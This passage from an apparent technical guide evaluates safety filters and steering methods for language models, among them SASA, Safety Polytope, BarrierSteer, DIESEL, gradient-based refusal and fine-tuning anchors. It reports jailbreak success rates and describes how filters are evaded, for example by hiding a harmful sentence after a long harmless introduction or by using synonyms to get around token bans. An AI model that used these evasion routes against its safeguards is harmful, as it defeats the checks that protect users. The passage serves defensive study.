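Here μ₁ is the non-toxic average, μ₂ the toxic average and Σ the spread that the two groups share. A text with hidden state g has the margin

m = w · (g − b) / ‖w‖

which is positive on the non-toxic side and negative on the toxic side.

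At each step, SASA takes the likely next tokens and calculates the margin the text would have with each one added. A softmax turns these margins into shares π that add up to 1, and the new probabilities follow from

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(βπ)

where β sets the strength. Suppose a toxic token has a probability of 0.75 and a harmless one 0.25, with shares of 0.4 and 0.6. At β = 10, the odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the toxic token shrink by a factor of e², to 0.41 to 1, and its probability drops to 29%. Ko and colleagues prove that no other rule achieves a better balance between high shares and closeness to the original probabilities, for a given β. The proof takes the margins as given.

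The midpoint b has no effect on this step, because it shifts every candidate's margin by the same amount and so cancels in the softmax. SASA therefore steers in the same direction throughout the embedding space, with no region where the steering stops. It favours the least toxic candidate even when all of them are well on the non-toxic side.

The team generated 25 short continuations of each prompt and scored them automatically for toxicity with Perspective API. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, Llama 2 7B produced at least one toxic continuation for 97% of prompts without SASA and for 45% with it. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has had safety training, the share fell from 89% to 17%. Running time for Llama 2 rose only from 2.9 to 3.1 hours.

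The main measure of side effects is perplexity, which is higher when a larger model assigns the text a lower probability. For Llama 2 it rose from 5.3 to 7.2 on the provocative prompts. At that perplexity, SASA did slightly better than RAD, an earlier method that needs a separately trained reward model. On ordinary prompts RAD did better, with an average worst-case toxicity of 0.143 at a perplexity of 6.4, compared with 0.146 at 7.3 for SASA. Perplexity doesn't measure whether a model has lost knowledge or started refusing harmless requests.

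Adding a blocklist of 403 words to SASA cut average worst-case toxicity on the provocative prompts from 0.43 to 0.18, so the learned direction had evidently let many of the listed words through. The blocklist also raised perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7.

These toxicity scores probably overstate how well SASA works. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, also published the training comments, so the test partly measures how well SASA learned what Jigsaw counts as toxic.

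### Safety Polytope: many learned faces

A single flat boundary is a poor fit if harm takes many forms. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, fit several at once. Their Safety Polytope counts a state as safe only if

φ_k · f ≤ ξ_k for every k from 1 to K

where f is a re-encoded version of the hidden state. The encoder multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix, which gives 16,384 numbers, and sets the negative ones to zero. Each inequality is a half-space, and together they enclose a polytope like the one CALM built from word pairs, but here training sets both the directions φ and the limits ξ.

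The training loss treats the two labels differently:

Σ over safe examples and all k of [κ + φ_k · f − ξ_k]₊ + Σ over unsafe examples of [κ − φ_z · f + ξ_z]₊

plus penalties that keep the numbers small and sparse. The bracket [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and κ is a safety margin. A safe example has to stay inside every face, while an unsafe one has to cross only the face z that the algorithm assigns to it. Different faces can therefore specialize in different harms, and to some extent they did, although the training data had no category labels. In texts about child abuse, one face responded mostly to bullying, another to sexual content and a third to kidnapping. Many other faces stayed inactive.

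For the main experiment, Chen and colleagues took the three most successful attacks on each model and recorded the hidden states at layer 20 while the model answered. If an answer was unsafe, they labelled every token in it unsafe.

When a state h₀ crosses a face during generation, the method looks for the nearest state h that satisfies all the limits:

minimize ‖h₀ − h‖₁ subject to φ_k · f(h) ≤ ξ_k for every k

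In practice it takes 100 small steps on a version of the problem that penalizes violations but doesn't forbid them, so the final state can still lie slightly outside the safe region.

The table averages the reported success rates for eight attacks and gives the ninth, an adaptive attack, separately. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

| Model | Eight attacks, before → after | Adaptive attack, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
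|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.0% → 0.05% | 60% → 2% | 45.8% → 45.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 50.2% → 1.7% | 100% → 14% | 63.4% → 63.3% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 18.5% → 0.8% | 100% → 100% | 52.7% → 52.7% |

The method stopped nearly all the standard attacks, but it gave Qwen2 no protection against the adaptive one. The exam scores also understate how much the steering can damage the model's output. Chen and colleagues report that the steering can produce incoherent text, especially on Ministral under attack. A garbled answer would count as a successful defence, and a multiple-choice exam on harmless questions wouldn't detect this incoherence.

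One variant of the defence writes "Sorry" instead of steering whenever a state falls outside the polytope. On Ministral this stopped almost every attack, but the MMLU score fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, so the polytope must have wrongly flagged many ordinary exam questions. With steering, these errors barely affected the score, probably because a small nudge seldom changes which option the model picks.

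The team also trained an ordinary neural classifier on the same data and used it for steering. On Ministral, the classifier labelled 92.9% of test examples correctly and the polytope 90.8%. But GCG, a gradient-based attack, succeeded 60% of the time with the classifier and 2% of the time with the polytope. A boundary can evidently classify examples well but be a poor guide to where a state should move, so steering needs to be tested separately from accuracy on labelled text.

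### BarrierSteer: curved boundaries and a direct formula

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the faces with small neural networks. Each network b_k gives a hidden state a number, and the state counts as safe if every number is at least 0. In training, as before, a safe state has to satisfy all the networks, and an unsafe one has to fail at least one by a set margin. Safety Polytope's boundary also bends in the space of hidden states, because the method sets negative values to zero, so the two methods differ only in how much their boundaries can bend. Tran and colleagues describe Safety Polytope as limited to linear boundaries, which is true only of its encoded features.

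BarrierSteer merges its networks into one function:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σ exp(−κ b_k(h))

B is a smooth approximation of the smallest network value b_k and never exceeds it, so if B is at least 0, every b_k is too. The parameter κ controls how closely B matches the smallest value. With κ = 10 and two networks whose values are 0.5 and 0.1, B is 0.098.

Let v be the change in the hidden state since the previous token, and ∇B the direction in which B rises fastest. If B is negative at the current state h, the method replaces h with

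h′ = h + max(0, −αB − ∇B · v) ∇B / ‖∇B‖²

where α sets the strength. Because this is a direct calculation, it took 2.4 milliseconds per steered token on Qwen2, compared with 191 for Safety Polytope's 100 steps.

Suppose B(h) = h in one dimension, so that negative numbers are unsafe, and the state has moved from −0.5 to −1. At α = 0.01, the setting in the main tests, the formula moves the state to −0.49. This reverses the drift, but the state is still unsafe and would need many more tokens to get close to the boundary. At α = 1, the formula moves the state to 0.5, well inside the safe set.

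The training data came from 320 harmful behaviours in HarmBench, and the test used 80 others. Tran and colleagues retrained Safety Polytope on the same data for comparison. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Model | Nine attacks: no defence | Safety Polytope | BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack: no defence | Safety Polytope | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 70% | 67% | 53% |
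| Ministral 8B | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.3% | 72% | 76% | 2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 62% | 63% | 25% |

Safety Polytope did much worse in Tran and colleagues' tests than in its own paper, and on Llama 2 it gave no protection. This may be partly because the two teams divided their data differently. Chen and colleagues held back a fifth of the attack strings for testing, so the same harmful request could appear in both training and testing with different wording. Tran and colleagues held back whole behaviours, which is a harder test and closer to real use. They also had a rival method to promote, though they tried other steering strengths for Safety Polytope and none closed the gap.

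At this setting the side effects were mostly small. MMLU scores fell by less than two points, and the share of XSTest's safe questions that the models refused rose by at most four points. But Qwen2's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 24.9% to 13.0%, which contradicts the claim that BarrierSteer preserves performance there. The drop was nearly the same with Safety Polytope and two simpler steering methods, and making BarrierSteer ten times weaker didn't restore the score, so the shared test setup may be the cause.

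Stronger steering is far more damaging, as these results for Qwen2 show:

| α | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Safe questions refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% |
| 0.1 | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% |

In a second experiment, Tran and colleagues trained a separate barrier for each of the 14 risk categories in WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful prompts. Without a barrier, Qwen2 gave harmful answers to 22.8% of the test prompts, which covered all 14 categories. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7% on average, and merging all 14 reduced it to 0.9%. When the merged barriers used linear boundaries instead of neural networks, the rate was 2.9%, so most of the reduction didn't depend on curved boundaries.

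The result for single barriers is surprising given Park and colleagues' finding that unsafe categories have little in common geometrically, but the two studies measured different things. Park and colleagues embedded short terms, and those embeddings mainly reflect topic. A chatbot's hidden states partway through an answer may also reflect that it is going along with a suspicious request, whatever the topic.

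### What the control-theory proofs cover

BarrierSteer takes its formula from control barrier functions, which engineers use mainly to keep robots within safe limits. Let z be a number that is positive while the system is safe and reaches 0 at the limit. The controller has to ensure that

dz/dt ≥ −αz

The closer the system is to the limit, the more slowly z is allowed to fall, and at the limit it is not allowed to fall at all. If z starts at 1, it is never less than e^(−αt), which is always positive, so a system that starts safe stays safe.

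*Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) applies this idea to an idealized transformer that replaces separate layers with a continuous flow, treating depth as time. A toxicity classifier scores the last token's vector, and z is a fixed limit γ minus that score. The controller can change the first token's vector without restriction.

That push reaches the last token only through attention, the step that mixes information between tokens. It can therefore directly change only the acceleration of z, not its speed, so the proof needs a second-order version of the condition. The central step shows that, at any given state and for almost all attention weights, a push on the first token can move the last token in every direction. A suitable push then exists wherever the classifier's score has a nonzero slope. The paper leaves the design of the controller to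 later work.

Keeping z positive still allows the score to hover just below the limit, where a small error could take it over. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, therefore require z to stay above a margin ε. They add a penalty such as

V(z) = log(z / (z − ε))

which grows without bound as z approaches ε, and a target level z_c to which the controller returns z whenever it falls below. They prove that z never drops below its starting value or z_c, whichever is smaller. With a limit of 0.5, a target of 0.3 and a starting z of 0.2, the toxicity score can never exceed 0.3.

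The proof assumes that the controller acts continuously and with unlimited force, and that the classifier is smooth. The starting state must not be heading towards the limit too fast, and the guarantee holds only while the controller's force still affects the score. Real models have a fixed number of layers and sample tokens, and the idealized model includes neither feature. Singh and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to the idealized model and its score, not to the behaviour of a deployed language model.

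Their simulation, in which two tokens move on a circle, does not fully match the proof. The score never crossed the limit in 150 runs, but z fell below the margin in 1.3% of them, probably because the simulated controller acts at intervals. The median closest approach to the limit was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for the earlier type of filter, but the average control effort rose from 0.43 to 24.2. When an adversary disturbed the controller slightly, 18% of runs crossed the limit, compared with 55% for the earlier filter.

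The theorem of Silvestre and colleagues holds for almost any smooth score, whether or not the safe set is correct. If someone swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels before training the classifier, the theorem would guarantee toxic output. A more likely mistake is to leave emergency medicine out of the training set, so that the boundary puts advice on treating a stab wound on the unsafe side. The controller would then reliably keep the model away from that advice, and a strict margin would also exclude some of the harmless text next to it. If the classifier gives a low score to some kind of fraud, the model can describe that fraud without violating the guarantee.

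Singh and colleagues cover one kind of classifier error, the difference between the real classifier's score and that of a smooth copy used by the filter. If the two scores never differ by more than η, a margin larger than η keeps the real score below the limit too. The difference between a classifier's score and actual harm has no such bound.

BarrierSteer's theorem is conditional in the same way, as Tran and colleagues acknowledge. It concerns the learned function B at one layer, in a small neighbourhood of the current state, and doesn't cover the later layers that turn that state into a word.

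### What learning leaves to the builder

With a learned boundary, designers don't have to decide whether "illegal" belongs in the safe set or the excluded set, or how much weight to give each spelling of "sorry". The model processes such words in context, and the training examples determine how much they matter. Learned directions also replace those set by hand, and BarrierSteer's results suggest that they work better. Steering along the plain difference between the safe and unsafe averages hardly reduced attacks on three of the paper's four models.

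Whoever prepares the labels now makes the decisions that used to go into the word lists. In SASA's data, a comment rated 0.1 counts as toxic just like one rated 0.9. A cutoff of 0.5 would have produced different averages and a different direction. The ratings also include any bias the raters have, such as bias against particular dialects. Safety Polytope and BarrierSteer apply the label for a whole answer to every token in it, so the harmless opening sentence of an unsafe answer can be used as an example of an unsafe state.

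The choice of categories and sources matters as much here as it does for an anchor list. The test prompts for the 14 merged barriers came from the same 14 categories, so the result doesn't show how well the barriers would work on other categories. SASA's training examples are comments, which may have little in common with a chatbot's step-by-step instructions. The monitor that Li and colleagues built did far worse on conversations from a new source, and nothing in these three methods prevents the same drop. Like an anchor list, the training set also needs harmless near-misses.

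Mistakes are also harder to trace and correct with a learned boundary than with a cone around each anchor. Changing one of SASA's two million labels would barely move the boundary, so a correction takes a batch of new examples and a refit. Refitting SASA means recalculating two averages and a spread, which takes little compute if the builder has stored the vectors. Neural barriers need retraining, but a builder who has trained one per category, as in the WildGuardMix experiment, can retrain the faulty one and merge it with the rest.

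## What the filter does when text comes near an excluded region

The builder chooses how a filter responds when it finds a text too close to the excluded anchors. From mildest to most severe, the filter can lower a token's score, rerank the candidates for the next token, forbid a token, begin a refusal or stop the answer. The milder responses interrupt fewer conversations, but they let more harmful content through, and the user often can't tell that a filter has acted.

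### Lowering a token's score

Softmax turns scores into probabilities, so subtracting b from one token's score multiplies its odds by e^(−b). For example, a token with a probability of 60% has odds of 1.5 to 1. Subtracting 2 from its score cuts the probability to 17%, and subtracting 5 cuts it to 1%. SASA's reweighting has the same kind of effect.

The user sees a fluent answer and no sign of a filter. The penalty fails when the model is nearly certain of the harmful token, as it often is under attack. If the token's probability is 99.9%, subtracting 5 from its logit still leaves it at 87%. The penalty also fails when a word has many chances to appear. A word with a 1% chance at each of 100 positions has a 63% chance of appearing at least once.

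A filter can also raise the scores of refusal words. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, ranked tokens by how much more probable safety training had made them, then added 5 to the scores of the top 50 at every step. On harmful requests to Qwen2.5 7B, a base model without safety training, the share of harmful answers fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. When they raised the scores of 50 random tokens instead, the share was 35%.

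That comparison is biased in favor of the chosen safety tokens. Random tokens are mostly rare, so they stay improbable even with 5 added to their logits, whereas the top ten safety tokens include "I", "or", "but" and the comma. Multiplying the odds of a comma by 148 at every step probably damages the text, and a garbled answer counts as safe. The experiment did not measure the quality of the answers or the effect on harmless requests.

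### Reranking the candidates

*DIESEL* compares whole continuations with written descriptions of forbidden content. It has excluded anchors but no safe ones, and it works as follows:

1. Take the model's five most probable next tokens.
2. Add each one to the answer so far, leaving out the user's prompt, and embed the result with a small sentence encoder.
3. Give each candidate a safety score γ, which is 1 minus its highest cosine similarity with any forbidden concept.
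4. If even the best γ is below 0.6, discard the answer and return a fixed refusal.
5. Otherwise, calculate p + 15dγ for each candidate, where p is its probability and d is the gap between the highest and lowest γ. Choose the candidate with the highest total.

Suppose the answer so far is "Here is how to make a", and consider two candidates. "Bomb" has a probability of 0.90 and a γ of 0.65, while "cake" has a probability of 0.02 and a γ of 0.90. The gap d is 0.25, so "bomb" scores 0.90 + 3.75 × 0.65 = 3.34. "Cake" scores 0.02 + 3.75 × 0.90 = 3.40, so the model writes "cake".

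The safest candidate gains 15d² over the least safe one, where d is the gap between them, so the effect shrinks quickly as the gap narrows. At a gap of 0.25 the gain is 0.94, enough to overturn almost any difference in probability. At 0.1 it is only 0.15, and "bomb" would be chosen. One more token changes the embedding of a ten-word answer far more than that of a 300-word answer, so reranking probably has most of its effect near the start. Later, the filter depends mainly on the cutoff in step 4.

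The team tested three safety-trained models on harmful requests disguised by four attacks. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded with and without DIESEL.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 93% → 22% | 88% → 24% | 91% → 35% |
| AutoDAN | 61% → 19% | 93% → 15% | 69% → 19% |
| DeepInception | 5% → 2% | 44% → 12% | 54% → 19% |
| GCG | 7% → 5% | 65% → 20% | 90% → 40% |

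These are large reductions for a method that needs no training. But against GCG, which adds a string of near-gibberish to the request, a simpler filter that rejected improbable prompts did better, stopping every attempt. DIESEL was also weaker when the underlying model had no safety training. On a version of Llama 3 with that training removed, 24% to 52% of harmful requests still got a harmful answer, depending on the category.

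There is little evidence on side effects. With DIESEL, each model lost at most one correct answer out of 50 on the MMLU exam and at most one out of 50 on a reading test. Short factual answers seldom come near concepts such as "Weapons" or "Drug Use", so these tests provide little evidence of how the filter would affect answers to a nurse's question on overdoses. The team found that raising the cutoff above 0.6 made the models much less useful, because the filter then rejected too many answers.

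Generation took 1.27 times as long with Llama 3 and about twice as long with the other two models. The encoder processes the growing answer five times for every token, or 1,000 times for a 200-token answer. It has only 24 million parameters, so the relative delay should be smaller with a larger language model.

The choice of concepts greatly affected how often attacks succeeded. In a separate test on Mistral, AutoDAN's success rate was 80% without a defence, 66% with 11 descriptions based on OpenAI's moderation categories, 36% with 12 long descriptions from an industry hazard list, and 20% with 42 short entries such as "Fraud" and "Guns". Combining all the lists reduced the rate to 8%. These figures don't match the main results, where the combined lists left AutoDAN at 15%, so only their order is informative.

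Short entries may have done better only because they are close to more text, including harmless text. Because the score depends on the closest concept, adding a concept can never raise γ, so it can only make the cutoff stricter. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, stayed at 36% or 37% with every list, but that test isn't designed to detect over-refusal.

In the published examples, a request for bomb-making instructions produced an opening about building a time machine, and a request for a racist website produced one about unity. An answer about identity theft offered a "secure and ethical version" of the request without describing it. Another answer contained an unfilled placeholder, and a political speech ended after the first three letters of "hate". The reranker probably selected the end-of-answer token at that point because ending the text adds nothing that could move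 it closer to a forbidden concept.

Swapping the topic does little harm when the request was malicious. But if the filter flags a harmless request by mistake, the user gets a confident answer to a different question. For example, if the filter replaced the name of a drug in medical advice, the advice would still read well but could be dangerous.

Reranking can also fail because DIESEL never removes a token once it has accepted it. It can accept several words that look harmless and reach a point where every way of finishing the sentence is harmful. Abstract categories such as misinformation are even harder to filter, because a false sentence and its correction may be very close together in embedding space.

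### Forbidding the token

Setting a token's score to a huge negative number reduces its probability to zero, so the model picks another token. Users notice only if the replacement is clumsy. But the model can still express the same content in other words. If the filter forbids "bomb", the model can write "explosive device" and continue with the same instructions. It may even spell "bomb" from smaller tokens, since most tokenizers can build a word in more than one way.

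In a reverse experiment, Wang and colleagues banned all 50 of their safety tokens, including "I" and "cannot", and harmful answers from the base model rose from 33.5% to 41.5%. They take this as evidence that safety depends on those few tokens. But 58.5% of the answers were still safe, which suggests that much of a model's behaviour can survive a token ban. Some of those safe answers may have been irrelevant text instead of refusals, since the model had no safety training.

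DIESEL's test on horror stories suggests the same thing, although it steered the model away from words without banning them. It used 19 negative concepts, including "blood", "ghost" and "haunted". A language model judged the result less frightening than the ordinary version in only 38% of cases, so a story can evidently stay frightening without staying close to the obvious words.

When a banned word has many synonyms, the model can easily express the same meaning another way, so the ban does the least damage to the text but also gives the least protection. Bans suit cases where the harm lies in the exact wording, such as a slur or a leaked password. For strings of several tokens, the filter should forbid the last token only when the earlier ones have just appeared. Otherwise, protecting one phone number could mean banning its final digits everywhere.

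### Beginning a refusal

A filter that recognizes a harmful request before the answer begins can write the first words of a refusal itself. D-STT writes them for every request, harmless or not. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) writes them only for prompts its detector flags. The detector extends GradSafe, an earlier method that used the single word "Sure".

The detector compares gradients instead of embeddings. For a given prompt and reply, the gradient is a list with one number per model weight, showing how a small change in that weight would make the reply more or less likely. The method, GCD, has five steps:

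1. Take ten safe and ten unsafe template prompts, and compute each one's gradients for the replies "Sure" and "Sorry".
2. Average the unsafe gradients into a reference. Keep only the parts of the model where unsafe prompts resemble this reference clearly more than safe prompts do.
3. For a new prompt, compute the same two gradients and average their cosine similarities with the reference over those parts. This gives one score for "Sure" and one for "Sorry".
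4. Flag the prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds.
5. If so, write one or two refusal tokens, such as the start of "Sorry, I can't", and let the model continue.

The headline claim of 52% fewer false positives than GradSafe matches only the XSTest results, where the reported rate fell from 7.11% to 3.33% on a test set that included XSTest's unsafe questions. On ToxicChat, the false-positive rate rose from 1.55% to 2.54%, while the share of harmful prompts caught rose from 66% to 73%. The third benchmark, AdvBench, has a false-positive rate of zero only because it contains no harmless prompts.

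The percentages also understate how often harmless requests are refused. Chiniya and colleagues define the rate as the share of harmless requests blocked, but their precision and recall figures show that they divided by all prompts, including harmful ones. On XSTest, GCD blocked 15 of the 250 harmless questions, or 6%, and GradSafe blocked 32, or 12.8%. The next table gives corrected results for each model. Judging by the same figures, about 36% of the ToxicChat messages in these runs are harmful, a much larger share than in the full dataset.

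| Model with GCD | XSTest, reported | XSTest, harmless questions blocked | ToxicChat, reported | ToxicChat, harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.3% | 6.0% | 7.4% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 8.7% | 15.6% | 15.2% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.6% | 10.0% | 12.4% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.4% | 11.6% | 13.8% | 21.7% |

It is also unclear how much the second anchor word contributed. If the threshold for "Sure" stays the same, requiring a second score to pass can only remove flags. Yet GCD flagged prompts that GradSafe missed, including one about whittling a knife to kill a sister, so its threshold for "Sure" must have been lower. The thresholds seem to come from performance curves on ToxicChat and XSTest, the same data used for the final scores, so results on new data will probably be somewhat worse.

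GCD refused some harmless questions, including how to whittle a knife, how to get scissors and how to kindly ask a roommate to move out. Chiniya and colleagues suggest adding such questions to the safe templates. That may help, but they also cite a GradSafe experiment in which going from two safe templates to ten made almost no difference. The unsafe templates need work too, because most request false news or false claims, and none contains a slur or a threat against a person.

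GCD added 13 to 18 milliseconds before the first token. This is surprisingly fast, since computing a gradient normally takes longer than reading the prompt. A builder should therefore measure the delay on their own hardware. Computing gradients also requires extra memory and access to the model's weights.

The user sees an ordinary refusal, which at least accurately reflects what happened. But GCD guarantees only the refusal's opening. The model still generates every later token, so "Sorry, I can't recommend this, but here is how it works" satisfies the guarantee. Some of LLaDA's unsafe answers had this form. GCD's evaluation would count such answers as refusals because it looks for phrases like "Sorry, I can't", which GCD itself inserts. The finished answer therefore needs a second check. The tests also cover only single messages, not conversations in which a user argues with the refusal.

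### Stopping the answer

Stopping generation is the only response that keeps the model from adding more text. DIESEL's cutoff and the monitor that Li and colleagues built both stop generation.

When the filter blocks an answer, the user sees only a short refusal if the service holds the text back until the end. If the service shows each word as the model writes it, the user has already read the beginning, which may include the harmful detail. The service can delete that text from the screen, but anyone recording the output will still have it.

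A filter that scores the similarity of the whole answer can also stop it too late. An embedding of 500 harmless words followed by one dangerous sentence mostly reflects the 500 words, so an attacker can hide the sentence by asking for a long introduction first. Scoring a moving window of recent sentences would reduce this problem but lose some context. False alarms do more harm when the filter stops the answer than when it responds in any other way, because the user loses the entire answer. A message that gives the reason and invites the user to rephrase makes it easier to recover.

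### Anchors that act during fine-tuning

Most of these responses work better if the model still assigns some probability to refusing. Reranking works only if at least one of the top five candidates is harmless, and a forced "Sorry" works only if the model finishes the sentence sensibly. Fine-tuning, or further training a finished model on new examples, can make both conditions fail. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on 5,000 examples, 500 of them harmful, the share of HarmBench requests that it answered harmfully rose from 7% to about 95%.

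Three recent methods use anchors to prevent this. Each adds a penalty, weighted by λ, to the ordinary training loss, which is low when the model gives the training answers a high probability.

#### Safety token regularization

Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, keep the scores of a few refusal tokens close to those of the original model:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × average over positions of Σ (original score − new score)²

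The sum runs over the chosen tokens, which come from "I", "cannot" and "can't". If the original model gives "cannot" a score of 8 at some position and the new model gives it 5, that position contributes 9 to the average.

Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, raised its rate of harmful responses from 0% to between 24% and 32%. With the penalty on "I" alone, the rate was 2.9% in one setting and 0% in the other. Fine-tuning on 100 deliberately harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate to 62.3% without the penalty, but the rate stayed at 0% with it. Llama 3 8B's rate rose from 12.7% to 47.3% without the penalty, and ended at 13.5% with the penalty on "I", 7.7% with it on "cannot" and 4.0% with it on both. The penalty barely changed the error on held-out Alpaca examples, but it made each training step take 1.34 times as long.

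The token "I" works surprisingly well for a poor marker of refusal in embedding space, and randomly chosen tokens also improved safety. The penalty may therefore help mainly by limiting how far the whole model drifts, and less because of what the tokens mean.

The formula also would not penalize a new model that kept "cannot" at 8 but raised "Sure" from 5 to 15, although a refusal would then be very unlikely because softmax depends on differences between scores. Bach and Tran chose larger values of λ for riskier data, but a company that fine-tunes models for customers may not know how risky its customers' data is. Finally, the method preserves the original model's behavior, including its mistakes.

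#### Constraining 50 tokens

The method that Wang and colleagues propose, PACT, constrains the 50 tokens from their ranking. At each position, it uses the original model's probabilities for those tokens to build a target:

target share of v ∝ original probability of v × safety weight of v

The safety weight is the average amount by which safety training raised that token's probability. The loss is then

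loss = ordinary loss + λ × average over positions of Σ target × log(target / new share)

with λ set to 3. The sum, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the new model's shares match the target.

Because the safety weights appear only in the target, the penalty isn't zero even for an unchanged model. Training therefore pushes the model beyond its original behaviour, towards the most heavily weighted tokens. This may explain why Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 9.5% of HarmBench requests before fine-tuning and to none afterwards. It could also cause over-refusal, which the experiments didn't measure.

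A harmful training example creates a further problem. To compute its probabilities, the original model has to read the harmful request and the beginning of a compliant answer, and this lowers its own tendency to refuse. PACT therefore also runs the original model on the answer alone, without the request, and mixes the two sets of scores:

mixed scores = (1 − c) × scores with the request + c × scores without it

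The mixing weight c rises when the new model spreads its probability over many safety tokens, which Wang and colleagues treat as a sign of uncertainty about refusing. Their formula applies a sigmoid to a difference that lies between −1 and 1, so c starts between 0.27 and 0.73, and equals 0.5 when the difference is zero. They describe c as small for harmless examples, but it falls towards zero only later in the answer, where a separate decay factor reduces it.

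Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B Instruct raised its rate of harmful answers on HarmBench from 7% to about 95%. With PACT, the rate rose to between 13.5% and 29.5%, depending on the task. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point on school mathematics and news sorting, and by three on judging film reviews.

Adding the components one at a time shows where the improvement came from. On the news task, a penalty on the whole vocabulary left the HarmBench figure at 73%. Limiting the penalty to the 50 tokens lowered it to 69%, adding the safety weights lowered it to 51.5%, and adding the scores computed without the request lowered it to 10.5%. The decay factor then raised it to 13.5%. No test combined the scores computed without the request with a penalty on the whole vocabulary, so the 50 tokens may be less important than the paper's title implies.

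#### Fixing the last hidden state

Safety Bottleneck Regularization, the method in *Safety Anchor*, anchors prompts instead of words. Before fine-tuning, the provider runs the original model on a few dangerous requests and stores the last hidden state for each. The loss is

loss = ordinary loss + λ × average over anchors of ‖new hidden state − stored hidden state‖²

with λ set to 50 and eight anchors in the main tests. If neither this state nor the unembedding vectors change, the scores for the first word of the reply to that request can't change either.

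The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on four tasks with 10% harmful examples. Without a defence, the model gave harmful responses to an average of 70.7% of unseen harmful requests. With the eight anchors, the figure was 5.7%, compared with 25.1% for the best rival method, and average task performance was unchanged at 78%. Training took 7% longer. The method also resisted a hidden trigger, where harmful examples train the model to comply whenever a request ends in a particular word. It reduced harmful responses to triggered requests from 65.7% to 4.7%.

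A single randomly chosen anchor worked almost as well as eight, with about 6% of responses harmful. Other dangerous requests probably lie close enough to the anchor that holding it in place also holds them in place, which fits the distances the team measured. The choice of layer mattered far more than the number of anchors. Applying the penalty to any of the earlier layers tested left more than half of the responses harmful, because later layers could learn to undo its effect.

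The penalty fixes only the state from which the reply begins, so its formal protection ends as early as GCD's. In practice, the complete replies were mostly harmless, presumably because a model that starts to refuse usually continues. The anchor pool and the test requests came from the same collection, so requests from a different source would be a harder test. The method works only if the original model already refuses harmful requests, and it doesn't stop attacks that don't change the weights, such as a disguised prompt.

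All three methods work only if the provider runs the training, because someone who downloads the weights can leave out the penalty. None of the studies tests whether the protected model more often refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous.

### Matching the response to the use

The severity of the response should depend on the filter's confidence and on how much harm a wrong decision would do. The choices in the table are judgements based on these results, because no study has compared all the responses on one model.

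| Use | Suitable response | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a chatbot's language polite | Lower the scores of rude words | Add a blocklist for words that must never appear |
| Steering fiction away from a theme | Rerank the candidates | Judge finished stories, because the theme can return in other words |
| Blocking a slur, password or other exact string | Forbid the token that would complete it | Cover alternative spellings and token splits |
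| Refusing a clearly harmful request | Begin a refusal | Check the rest of the answer as well |
| Catching harm that appears partway through an answer | Stop and explain why | Delay the display so that the check runs first |
| Answering medical, legal or technical questions | Refuse or stop openly | Avoid reranking, which can change a fact without warning |
| Letting customers fine-tune a model | Add an anchor penalty during training | Keep a separate filter for disguised prompts |

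## Setting the threshold and testing the filter

A filter acts only when a score crosses a threshold, whether it refuses, reranks or stops an answer. A stricter threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Neither is enough alone to judge a filter, because a filter that flags everything has perfect recall.

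### Separate data for anchors, calibration and testing

A fair test needs anchor data to build the two sets, calibration data to set the threshold and test data to measure the finished filter, with no text shared between them. A test request that is also an anchor has a cosine of 1 with itself, so almost any rule will catch it. A reworded copy of an anchor is nearly as easy to catch. The builder should therefore divide the data by underlying request and keep all versions of one request together, as Tran and colleagues did when they held back whole behaviours.

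The work then goes in this order:

1. Write down the highest acceptable false-positive rate, and whether it applies to each message or to each answer.
2. Choose the encoder, the anchors and the rule using the anchor data alone.
3. Score the harmless calibration texts and set the threshold that meets the target.
4. Freeze everything.
5. Run the test data once and report the results.
6. If the results lead to new anchors, repeat steps 3 to 5 with fresh test data.

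Step 4 is easy to skip, as the tests of Gradient-Controlled Decoding apparently did.

### From a target rate to a threshold

Suppose the target is a false-positive rate of 1% and the builder has 1,000 harmless texts. The threshold goes between the tenth and eleventh highest scores, so that ten texts exceed it. With only 200 texts, two would exceed it, and one odd message could move the threshold a long way.

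The calibration texts also have to resemble what users send. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on MTK, a detector that is close to an anchor-set filter. MTK has 800 harmless and 800 malicious anchor prompts. At each layer of a language model, it ranks all the anchors by closeness to the new prompt and averages the ranks of the nearest harmless ones. It then flags prompts whose average ranks across the layers look unusual for harmless text.

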